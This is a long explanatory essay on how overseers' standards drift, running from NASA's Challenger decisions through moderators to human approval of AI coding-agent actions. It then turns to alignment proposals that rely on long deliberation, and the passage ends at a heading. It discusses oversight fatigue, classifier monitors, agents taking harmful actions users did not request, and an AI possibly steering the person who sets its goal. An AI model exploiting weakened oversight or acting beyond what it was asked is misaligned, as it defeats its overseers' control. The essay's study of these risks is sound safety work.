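On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas had escaped through it. Engineers had known for years about damage to the rings. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how NASA and its contractor, Morton Thiokol, came to regard the damage as acceptable, a process she called the normalisation of deviance.

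The design allowed for no damage to the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They investigated, concluded that the ring could lose more material and still seal the joint, and accepted the risk. Later flights brought more damage. Vaughan found that engineers repeatedly noticed a warning sign, officially acknowledged the added risk, reviewed the evidence, accepted the risk and launched again. Each safe return made the damage seem more normal, and the engineers compared new damage with what they had already accepted instead of with the original design. On a flight in April 1985, one ring failed completely and gas damaged its backup, but shuttle flights continued.

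The night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation. The presidential commission that investigated the accident compared all the earlier flights. It found ring damage on all four flights with joints at 63°F (17°C) or colder, but on only three of the 20 warmer flights.

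In Vaughan's account, people mostly followed the rules and recorded their reasons, and the managers did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. Each decision she described went only a little further than the last, so a reviewer who compared it with the one before would have found little to object to.

Repeatedly escaping harm is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. If every launch had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, there would still have been about a 38% chance that the first 24 all succeeded (0.96²⁴ ≈ 0.38).

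Vaughan knew that the case she studied had ended in disaster. NASA had also accepted risks in hundreds of other critical parts that never caused an accident, and the records of those decisions might look much the same. But NASA repeated the pattern before it lost the shuttle Columbia, which broke up on re-entry in 2003 because foam from its fuel tank had struck its wing during launch. Investigators found that NASA had gradually stopped treating foam strikes as a serious danger because earlier shuttles had survived them.

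The students in Levari's experiments became stricter when bad cases grew rare, while NASA became more tolerant as warning signs accumulated. Feedback may explain some of the difference. The students received none, but NASA's engineers took each safe landing as evidence that they had been right. Overseers who approve an AI agent's slightly unusual actions for months without visible harm are in a similar position to the engineers.

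### Content moderators

Content moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules, often hundreds of times a day, and many of the posts show violence or abuse, which can harm the moderators. A 2024 survey of 213 moderators by Spence and colleagues found that more than a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress, and those who saw disturbing material more often tended to be more distressed. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health.

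We know much less about whether moderators' standards change. A moderator who has become numb might leave up posts they would once have removed, while one who is anxious or burnt out might remove too much. Some experiments have found numbing in other people. In 1984, Linz, Donnerstein and Penrod showed men a film containing violence against women on each of five days. By the end, the men rated the films as less violent. Compared with men who had not seen the films, they also judged the victim in a filmed rape trial to be less badly injured. Employers of moderators should worry about this kind of carryover to new cases, though five days of films are weak evidence about years of moderation.

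Moderators' beliefs can change too. In 2019, the journalist Casey Newton reported that some moderators in Phoenix, Arizona, had begun to believe conspiracy theories in the posts they reviewed. These are anecdotes, and we don't know how common such changes are. To measure drift, platforms would need to have moderators judge the same posts again at intervals, and to account for rule changes, since a moderator who follows a new rule correctly will reach different verdicts.

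### When a changed standard is an improvement

A changed standard can reflect learning. A reviewer who has seen 2,000 requests to restart a server, and knows that none caused trouble, has good reason to approve the next one faster than in their first week. If attackers then find a way to exploit restarts, the reviewer should become stricter.

Levari and colleagues also distinguish useful changes from mistaken ones. They think a shopper should broaden their idea of a ripe banana when yellow ones run short, but a radiologist shouldn't broaden their idea of a tumour because tumours are rare. They take no position on whether it is good or bad that words such as "aggression" and "trauma" have acquired wider meanings. The students in their ethics experiment were inconsistent, but "error" may be too strong a word, because their later verdicts may have been the better ones. A real ethics board might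 be right to reject the itching study that they rejected.

Experts can also disagree for good reasons. Edwards, Yeates and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding contexts and mechanisms through which video based benchmarking promotes alignment*, note that some researchers treat differences between examiners' scores as error, while others value them as legitimate differences between experts. When one expert's judgment changes over ten years, that change could likewise be error or a legitimate difference.

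One useful test is to restore the earlier mix of cases. If a standard has moved only because bad cases became rare, it should move back when they become common again, as the colour experiments suggest. If it moved because the reviewer learned something about server restarts, it should stay where it is. Asking the reviewer for the evidence behind the change is less dependable. NASA's engineers could have offered calculations and a list of safe landings, but we can learn little from a safe landing about how close the seal came to failing, so the evidence also needs checking.

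### What the usual checks can and can't catch

Anchor cases are old cases with agreed verdicts that an organisation uses to train reviewers or to test them later. They are the best of the usual checks because they don't depend on what colleagues currently think. In the school tests that Palermo studied, hidden benchmarks made up 5% of the marking, and supervisors rechecked the work of markers who did badly. But the quality of anchors depends on the people who set them. If senior staff rescore the anchors every year to keep them up to date, the anchors will drift with the staff, but if nobody rescores them, reviewers have to keep matching verdicts that may have become wrong. An organisation can keep both the original verdict and any later one, with the reasons for the change. Anchors also don't cover kinds of request that didn't exist when the anchors were chosen.

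The school tests used double marking, in which two people judge the same case independently, for 15% of answers. It exposes a marker whose standard has moved away from everyone else's, but not drift that both markers share. Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* says more generally that agreement between markers can't establish how inaccurate they are. Agreement can even improve during drift. Hoskens and Wilson, in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, found that essay markers drifted towards the average over five successive periods, which doesn't show that the average was right.

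Rotation brings in people who haven't spent years with the same cases. A newcomer may ask why everyone approves a request that the written policy forbids. This outside view may not last, since newcomers usually learn the job from the existing team. Having them judge a set of anchor cases before they meet the team would help by giving the organisation a record of an outsider's judgments.

Outside auditors have the best chance of noticing that a whole group's standards have shifted, provided they can see the original cases and not just the group's summaries. NASA had outside safety advisers before the Challenger accident, but Vaughan found that they depended heavily on NASA for information. An auditor of AI oversight could ask for a random sample of old and new requests, with the verdicts and dates removed, and judge them all against the first year's policy. If the auditor approves far fewer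 of the recent requests than the team did, the team should have to explain why. Auditors' standards can drift too, particularly if they have worked for years in the same industry as the people they audit.

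## What happens when people supervise AI systems for hours?

Like radar observers and exam markers, software developers who work with AI coding agents now judge one item after another, and nearly every item is fine. These agents write code, edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. Many stop before a risky step and show a permission prompt, which displays the command and lets the developer approve or reject it. Anthropic makes Claude Code, a widely used coding agent. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how such prompts can lead to approval fatigue, in which people approve requests with less and less scrutiny as the requests accumulate.

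### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a direct test of 1,053 professional testers, whom the company hired through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

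The testers rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier (an AI model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe) decides instead of the user. The classifier blocked 89%. The published totals are enough to work out how often the testers and the classifier agreed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
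| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People would have added little to the classifier, since they caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands it missed. Using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline looks like fatigue, but most of the misses must have another cause, because testers who had barely started were already approving five dangerous commands out of six. They may have expected every command to be harmless, or not understood what the dangerous one would do.

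The testers also had nothing at stake. A developer whose own database was at risk would probably read more carefully, so 13.6% may be too low for real work. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic sells the product that contains the classifier and published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so an independent replication would be valuable.

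The fall from 17% to 5% is less certain than the overall rate. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether it randomised when that command appeared. If it didn't, the late group may contain more people who click "approve" without reading, because such people get through more prompts in a session. Detection would then be lower in the late group even if nobody's attention had declined.

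Anthropic also doesn't report how often testers rejected harmless commands (the false-alarm rate), so we can't tell whether their sensitivity fell or their criterion shifted. Suppose they rejected 3% of harmless commands early in a session. If they still rejected 3% later on, d′ fell from about 0.9 to 0.2, and they had nearly lost the ability to tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. If they rejected only 0.5% later on, d′ stayed at about 0.9, and they had only become more reluctant to reject commands. Planted test commands might help with reluctance, but people who can't tell what a command does need a clearer prompt.

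### Approvals in everyday work

Anthropic reports that, outside the experiment, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure is hard to interpret by itself, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of commands.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan outlines a whole task, so judging one takes more thought than judging a command. The contrast suggests that people who approve commands with little scrutiny will still disagree with the agent when they have thought about the question. But preference may also explain some of the difference, since a developer may reject a sound plan in favor of another approach, while few people care how an agent lists the files in a folder. The rejection rate also doesn't measure how many bad plans they approved.

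Users' settings are better evidence that people tire of permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without their approval, and nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Most fatigue research assumes that the observer keeps watching the screen, but these users had set the system to run commands without their review.

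Anthropic also had an AI model grade the harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, and may have used the two for different work. Anthropic gives no comparable figures for sessions that were never flagged.

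### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, suggests a more favourable explanation for why people stop reading prompts. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions behind them, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, typically about 45 seconds.)

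Anthropic thinks experienced users have stopped approving each step and now let the agent work, stepping in when something goes wrong. This could well be an improvement, because someone who reads 200 approval prompts has less time to notice that the agent has misunderstood the whole task. Software is also unusually easy to check afterwards because the developer can run it.

The Decoder, a technology news site, was less impressed and stressed that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The reasons people interrupt also leave room for doubt. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions, and the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but none of the main categories was about stopping a dangerous action. People could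 therefore learn to get more useful work out of an agent and still become worse at protecting themselves from it.

Anthropic notes that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which would need more interruptions regardless of how well they supervised. New users start with manual approval switched on, so some of the change may come from people finding the setting they already preferred. The group that reaches 750 sessions also excludes people who disliked the agent and quit after ten.

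The newer style also changes the user's job from approving actions to monitoring them. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length of the longest turns (the top 0.1%) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anyone who watched for that long would be doing something like Mackworth's clock test, with no way to slow events down. Most people presumably do something else and check back occasionally. To find out whether this shift reflects decay or better supervision, a company could plant the same harmful actions in the sessions of new and experienced users and count how many each group stopped in time. Interruption rates can't answer this because they leave out the problems nobody noticed.

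### When more review makes a system less safe

A cautious organisation might respond to all this by sending more actions to a person. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simple model of a tiring reviewer to show how that can backfire:

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − s·max(0, ℓ − C))

Here r is the reviewer's reliability, or the chance that they catch a dangerous action, and ℓ is the number of requests they have reviewed. C is how many they can review before they start to tire, s is how much reliability they lose with each request after that, and r_min is the lowest value r can reach. Turan sets s to 0.02 and r_min to 0.2. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request. By the 50th, reliability is 1 − 0.02 × 25 = 0.5, and at the 65th it reaches the minimum of 0.2.

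Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a day, ten of them dangerous. One policy sends all 200 to the reviewer. Another sends only the 40 that an automatic filter rates most suspicious, nine of which are dangerous, and lets the rest run. Under both policies, the dangerous actions are spread evenly through the reviewer's queue.

| | Reviewer sees 40 | Reviewer sees all 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions that skip review | 1 | 0 |
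| Reviewer's average reliability | 94% | 38% |
| Dangerous actions the reviewer misses | 0.5 | 6.2 |
| Total missed, of 10 | 1.5 | 6.2 |

The extra 160 requests contain only one dangerous action, and reading them uses up the attention the reviewer needed for the other nine. Sending too few requests is also risky, because nobody catches the filter's mistakes. In Turan's own simulation, which used 125 deliberately difficult actions, the best policy for a capacity of 25 sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action was sent.

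The order of the queue matters a great deal in this model. If the reviewer could read the 40 most suspicious requests first, reading the other 160 afterward would slightly reduce the total missed, to about 1.3. That could work for an audit at the end of the day, but not for permission prompts, because the agent is waiting for an answer and nobody knows what it will ask next.

Turan assumed the reliability curve and did not measure it in people, as the paper states, so an organisation can't use the numbers to work out how many requests its reviewers can handle. The model also has no breaks, and its reviewer starts out perfect, while the testers in Anthropic's experiment caught only about 17% even early on. Reducing the number of requests would help such reviewers much less, since they miss most dangers even when they are fresh. However, the model may understate the benefit of filtering in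 one respect, because the filter raises the share of dangerous actions in the queue from 5% to 22.5%, and people are better at finding things that are more common.

The number of requests will grow as people run several agents at once. Ten agents that each ask 20 questions an hour would send their overseer a question every 18 seconds. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists failures of concern, including oversight that becomes overloaded faster than people can intervene.

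### Automation complacency

People may check an AI system less even when they aren't tired, because it is usually right. Psychologists call this automation complacency. A related problem, automation bias, is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong.

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people fly a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. People missed far more of the system's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. When monitoring the system was their only job, they were good at catching its failures in both cases. So people could detect the failures, but they focused on their other tasks when the automation seemed dependable.

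Users of coding agents are in the worse of those two situations. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that the user has to pursue their own goal and oversee the agent at the same time. It also cites research on experienced developers who assumed that an agent would do what its plan said, and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

Checking less is sometimes sensible. If a system makes one serious mistake in 10,000 actions and each check takes 30 seconds, even a perfect checker will spend about 83 hours for every mistake found. That time may be worth spending to protect a hospital's records, but not to prevent a typing error. People are complacent only when they check less than the stakes justify, and to judge that, they need a decent estimate of how often the system fails. They can't get one from a long run of approvals without visible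 trouble, as NASA's experience with damaged seals showed.

### Loss of skill

An overseer who has lost the skill to judge the work takes longer to recover than one who has only become complacent. The most discussed evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI systems can mark possible growths on the screen during the exam. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) asked whether doctors who get used to this help become worse at finding growths without it.

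Researchers studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and suspected that over-reliance on the AI was partly to blame.

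The study did not assign patients at random and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that seasonal differences, a longer-term trend or a change in the mix of patients could explain the drop. The last is a particular worry because the doctors used AI for some patients in the second period, and those they examined without it may have been less likely to have adenomas.

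A later Norwegian trial found no loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
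| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting level, after adjustment for differences between patients. This trial is the better test because its measurements were planned in advance and the AI was removed completely. It isn't conclusive, because the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a drop from 28% to about 23%, and three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

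In a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, doctors' adenoma detection kept improving even in examinations without AI, which the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* took as reassuring. But a letter in the same journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), pointed out that doctors found more than twice as much invasive cancer in the examinations without AI as in those with it. It suggests that the AI may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. This was an observational study, so the patients may have differed in ways nobody recorded. Still, an AI company that judged its overseers by how many problems they reported could make the same mistake, because an overseer with an AI assistant might report more small faults each month while missing a serious one.

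### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues combine these problems into one argument, that "oversight degrades the overseer". Good oversight requires attention, an up-to-date understanding of what the agent is doing, and enough skill in the underlying work to notice a mistake. People keep these abilities by using them, and working with an agent gives them few chances to do so. Overseers therefore get worse at the job as agents improve, and the cases that still need a person are the rare and difficult ones. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, after studying industrial plants.

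AI systems add a feedback loop that the factories Bainbridge described didn't have. AI companies use people's approvals to evaluate their systems and sometimes to train them. A tired overseer is more likely to approve a plan that is confident and easy to skim. Even if no one intends it, training that counts such approvals as successes will favour these plans, which give the next overseer less reason to read closely.

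There is good reason to think people check reliable automation less, but the evidence that they lose skill is mixed. Mitchell and colleagues offer the feedback loop as a possibility, without data from a deployed system. They also rely on developers' own accounts of boredom and on a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI. Neither measures whether an overseer catches fewer mistakes.

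The Polish doctors' detection rates may have fallen because they had been using AI to do their work, which is different from overseeing it. Someone who reviews an agent's code three days a week and writes their own for two might keep their skills. If so, skills decline because people stop doing the work themselves, and an organisation can prevent this by having reviewers keep doing some of it, though it would lose some productivity.

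Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that require the user to keep track of a whole plan. That difference is real, but the rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users suggests that some adaptation is already happening. Mitchell and colleagues also address the objection that better explanations would solve the problem, answering that people seldom read explanations closely and may trust a system more because it gives one.

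Mitchell and colleagues' remedies include having overseers write down their own judgment before they see the agent's recommendation, and regularly do part of the work without AI. They also suggest planting known errors and giving anyone who misses them a break or more training. An organisation could watch for review times that shrink while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues admit that this amounts to workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. For example, a reviewer who knows the company is timing them can leave each request open for a minute without reading it.

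### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to supply them in a form that people can oversee. Under the European Commission's current text, overseers must be able to follow, override and stop the system, and to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on it too much. When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The Act allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

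These duties do not apply yet. They were originally due to take effect on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. In a 2026 amendment, the European Union postponed them to December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Ordinary software development isn't among the listed uses, so Article 14 won't cover most permission prompts in coding agents.

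Article 14 sets no limit on how long a person may oversee a system and doesn't require breaks or tests with planted errors. Awareness is a weak substitute for these measures, because people on short sleep didn't realise how impaired they were, and warning students that blue dots would become rare didn't stop them from changing what they counted as blue. The two-person rule should catch more mistakes, though not as many if both people see the system's answer first, because the same wrong suggestion can mislead them both.

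## Which alignment proposals need one mind to deliberate for a very long time?

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. A few alignment plans call for centuries of deliberation. Nobody can yet write down a goal that an extremely powerful AI could safely pursue, and a mistake might be impossible to correct. If people can't work out a safe goal before someone builds such a system, they could try to delegate the work to someone with more time.

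### Christiano's virtual person

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" for giving an AI a way to work out its goal instead of stating the goal itself. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, turned this idea into a precise definition. (Paul Christiano later helped to develop the training of AI from human feedback.)

Researchers first record a real person in great detail. The definition takes the simplest mathematical system that matches the recordings as an emulation of that person. It then places the emulated person in a hypothetical environment with vast computing power, where they can think for as long as they need. Whatever goal they eventually settle on becomes the AI's goal.

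The AI only has to estimate what the virtual person would conclude, and it may not need to run the simulation to do that, much as a strong chess player can often tell who will win before the game ends. But if the AI could get a good estimate only by running the whole simulation, someone might really live through those centuries.

The virtual person needs stamina and sanity even if they never exist. If they would become delusional after 300 years, an AI that predicted them perfectly would adopt a goal chosen by a deluded person.

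According to *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the virtual person can create copies of themselves for company. A long series of copies could also solve the problem of stamina. Each would start from the original recording, as fresh as the person was on the first day, then work for a month and leave notes for the next. However, adding copies wouldn't remove the person's blind spots, because every copy would share them.

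One early worry was that the AI might influence the person whose conclusion it was waiting for. A virtual person with unlimited computing power could simulate the AI or reason about what it would do, which might let the AI steer them towards a goal that was easy to achieve. Some people who discussed the proposal suggested giving the virtual person no outside input. This would also prevent anyone outside from telling them that their thinking had gone wrong, whereas confined crews could talk to mission control.

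Christiano claimed only that the proposal was the first precise goal he knew of that was "not terrible", meaning it wouldn't obviously lead to disaster if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI, and when he announced the post, he told readers they wouldn't want to run an AI with these values. He thought a precise definition was still useful because people could make precise objections to it.

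Christiano later proposed an alternative, the approval-directed agent, which *Superintelligence 21* also describes. Such an agent has no long-term goal and takes whichever action it predicts a human overseer would rate most highly after long consideration. The overseer still has to deliberate, at least hypothetically, but about one action at a time. A bad judgment would then spoil one action instead of permanently setting the AI's goal. Christiano's later idea of HCH goes further by replacing the long-lived thinker with many copies who each think briefly.

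### Could the virtual person become "very twisted"?

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who has worked on defining human values for AI, objected that people could become "very twisted" in such an environment, in ways that nobody can predict. He also worried about social pressures among the people inside, and about futures that look wonderful to anyone evaluating them but are terrible.

Armstrong's main point was that indirect normativity can't define human values, although it might still be a useful way to find out what they are. If a person's values were by definition whatever they would conclude in the ideal environment, the process couldn't give the wrong answer. But we can already describe ways it would go wrong, so we must have some other idea of what the person values.

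One reply was that the people inside the process can worry about all this too. They could quarantine part of the process, watch how the people there behaved and correct any problem they noticed. If we can foresee a failure, so can they, and they would have much more time to prevent it.

Armstrong thought this was useful but not sufficient. The people inside might not think of the problem, or might do so only after they had changed too much to care. Including many different people would make it more likely that someone noticed, but would also allow more harmful group dynamics. He therefore wanted people to look for flaws before anyone started the process. This seems right, because a safeguard that depends on the virtual person's good judgment is most likely to fail when that judgment does, and an early warning from someone who hasn't spent centuries inside avoids this problem.

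In a separate discussion, Christiano gave a different kind of answer, saying that the deliberation should continue until we expect it to have converged adequately. A person whose views settled after 20 years wouldn't need to stay sane for 1,000.

Convergence tells us when to stop, but it doesn't tell us whether the answer is good. Suppose that we could place someone's views on a 100-point scale, that they moved 20 points in the first century, and that each later century brought half as much change as the one before. The total change would approach

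20 + 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 40 points

In the seventh century, the person's views would move by only about 0.3 points, so the process would have converged for practical purposes, 40 points from where they began. They might have corrected a serious mistake or slowly talked themselves into one, and the shrinking changes would look the same in both cases. Views can also stop changing because a mind has become rigid.

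Running several copies separately would be a better test. If they settled on very different views, the answer would depend partly on chance. If they all agreed, chance would be a less likely explanation, but they could still share a bias from the original person or the environment. Running different people in different environments would test for that bias, but they might well fail to agree, since people could reasonably end up with different values.

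### Researchers who run faster than everyone else

In Christiano's scheme, a virtual person settles what an AI should want. Emulated researchers could instead look for ways to make AI safe, and other people could check some of their results. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), David Dalrymple, known as davidad, discussed such a plan with Anders Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart and the organiser, jacobjacob. Dalrymple had said in a talk that the plan might produce human emulations before 2040, given unlimited funding. The hope was to run alignment researchers faster and to have more reason to trust them than an AI system built from scratch.

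The plan starts with a preserved human brain. Technicians would slice it, expand the tissue to 11 times its size in every direction and photograph it with microscopes. They would need to record how the neurons connect and which proteins sit in their membranes, since those proteins affect how signals travel. Meanwhile, researchers would grow small clumps of human brain tissue, record the living tissue's activity, and use the results to learn how to predict a brain's activity from pictures of its structure. A computer would then run the resulting model of the whole brain.

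Davidad estimated the cost of the microscopes during the conversation:

- A human brain and spinal cord take up about 1,400 cubic centimetres, or 1.9 cubic metres after expansion.
- One microscope covers about 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres a second, so the job needs 1.9 × 10¹⁴ seconds of microscope time.
- Finishing in ten years (about 3 × 10⁸ seconds) would take some 600,000 microscopes.
- At $200,000 each, they would cost about $120 billion.

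Researchers could use powerful X-ray machines instead, for about $3 billion, if they could infer the proteins from the shapes of the cells. Nobody knew whether that inference was possible.

The finished emulation might not be able to deliberate for long. In the comments, davidad wrote that an emulation made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories, like the patient H.M. after his brain surgery. It could perhaps answer a question that took a few minutes, but it couldn't spend a year building a theory, because it would keep forgetting what it had worked out. The forgetting would also keep it from drifting very far, which is an advantage in an overseer. Davidad thought such emulations might be enough if many short pieces of thinking could replace long ones, but he was unsure that they could. He also said he was no longer pursuing emulation, partly because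 he doubted that even emulations that could form memories would solve the problem.

Other commenters disagreed about what ordinary human researchers could achieve in a hundred years. One thought they could probably solve alignment, if it has a solution. Another guessed they would kill everyone by relying on a plausible idea that didn't work. Neither mentioned fatigue or madness. They disagreed about whether people can recognise a correct answer in a field where a wrong one may look just as good, and a researcher with perfect stamina could still fail at that.

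Running at high speed would also isolate the researchers from everyone else. To fit 100 years of research into two calendar years, they would have to run at 50 times human speed. If a colleague outside took an hour to reply to a message, the researchers would experience a wait of about two days. A week-long laboratory experiment would seem to take nearly a year. They could talk normally only to people running at a similar speed, so an emulated research team would be a small, closed community even if nobody intended this. One commenter added that an emulation would need a simulated body and interesting surroundings to stay sane, which would make it more expensive to run.

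### How far brain emulation has come

As of 2026, nobody is close to emulating a person. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986, yet "finish the C. elegans upload" was still on davidad's list of things to fund in 2023. In 2024, scientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A computer model based on it correctly predicted which neurons help the fly respond to the taste of sugar, but the model's connections never change, so it can't learn. In 2025, another group published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with around 200,000 cells.

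A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as the fly's. Size isn't the only obstacle, as the worm shows. A wiring diagram records which neurons connect but leaves out much of what determines how strongly they affect each other and how those effects change with experience. These changes matter more for a century of deliberation than for a quick reaction to sugar.

Computing power is another obstacle. One commenter on davidad's plan estimated that running a single emulation would take about 300,000 times the processing power of GPT-4, a leading AI model at the time. The estimate is the product of several guesses and could easily be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. If it is even roughly right, running an emulation at the speed of a human researcher would cost far more than hiring one. The commenter also thought that anyone with that much computing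 power would probably use it to build some other powerful AI first.

### Would an emulation still agree with the original?

In 2025, the researcher Cole Wyeth proposed making emulations without scanning a brain, by training an AI to imitate a particular person so closely that it would think and choose as they do. Once the technology had been well tested, Wyeth wanted to emulate more than ten people so that the others could restrain anyone who turned out to be dangerous, and also so that the emulations would have company.

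One critic replied that his own values had changed over the past ten years, so a copy that ran much faster than him would soon disagree with him. At 1,000 times human speed, a copy would live through ten years in less than four days. By then, the original might not want to leave it in charge, even if it had started as a perfect copy.

Wyeth answered that people usually endorse the way their values change. He felt protective towards the person he had been 10 or 15 years earlier. The critic thought most of this endorsement was empty, because people judge their past changes by the values they have now. The critic wanted to know whether his own past self would have approved of the change, and he could imagine a version of himself, hundreds of years on, that he would find horrifying. Wyeth thought values become much more stable once a person grows up. The critic agreed, but said that they still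 change over decades and that people are bad at predicting how.

The critic's argument is stronger where oversight is concerned. People hand over power at the start, so they need to know whether they would accept the emulation's later values, and the later mind's satisfaction with itself doesn't show whether they would. But requiring them to approve every change would be too strict, because it would prevent the emulation from learning anything they would at first find shocking. A reasonable compromise would be for the emulation to explain each major change to the person it was copied from, who could ask questions and reject it. An emulation running at high speed would have to stop and wait for the answer.

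Wyeth also said he wasn't sure an individual's values always settle into a single stable state, and guessed that the result depends on the person's environment. If so, Christiano's condition that deliberation continue until it converges may never be met, or the same person may reach different conclusions in different surroundings, in which case whoever designed the surroundings would have helped choose the AI's goal.

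Some uses of an emulation would not require long deliberation. Wyeth suggested running an emulation of a person for only 20 seconds to predict whether that person would soon regret a step in their reasoning. The person would remain in charge, and the emulation would have almost no time to change.

### The long reflection

The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord have proposed that humanity spend a long period thinking about what is valuable before making irreversible decisions, such as how to use the resources of other star systems. They call this the long reflection. It would begin once people had reduced the risk of extinction to a very low level. Supporters have suggested it might last anywhere from a few centuries to a million years.

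This proposal doesn't need anyone to live unusually long. People would study, argue, retire and die, and others would take their place. Each person would need only ordinary stamina, and most would spend their lives among family and friends. Newcomers could also question assumptions that their elders had stopped noticing.

Replacing people doesn't keep a society's values stable, though. A reflection that lasted 10,000 years would span 250 working lives of 40 years each. If each generation passed on 99% of its values and the losses were never reversed, only about 8% of the original values would survive (0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08). Some of that change might be what the reflection was for, since a society that fixed its values permanently in 1700 might have locked in slavery. But the people who set up the reflection couldn't know in advance how much of the change would be moral progress and how much would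 be accident, fashion or propaganda.

Wei Dai, who writes about the philosophical problems of AI alignment, thinks that an individual deliberating alone is very likely to get stuck or go badly wrong, and that groups often do too. In his view, civilisation as a whole seems to make progress in the very long run, but the process is fragile and nobody knows how to preserve it or reproduce it artificially. This is a reason to prefer a large society to one virtual person, but also a reason not to assume that a society will succeed just because it has a lot of time.

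A long reflection would also need protection from competition. If several countries or AI systems were competing for resources, any that stopped to think for a century would lose. The economist Robin Hanson has objected that only a very powerful world government could hold back everyone who wanted to move ahead. Such a government might also restrict which ideas people could consider, which would undermine the reflection. A shorter pause would require less government control. Dai would like to halt AI development for at least several decades while people work out how to tell good philosophical reasoning from bad.

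### Coherent extrapolated volition

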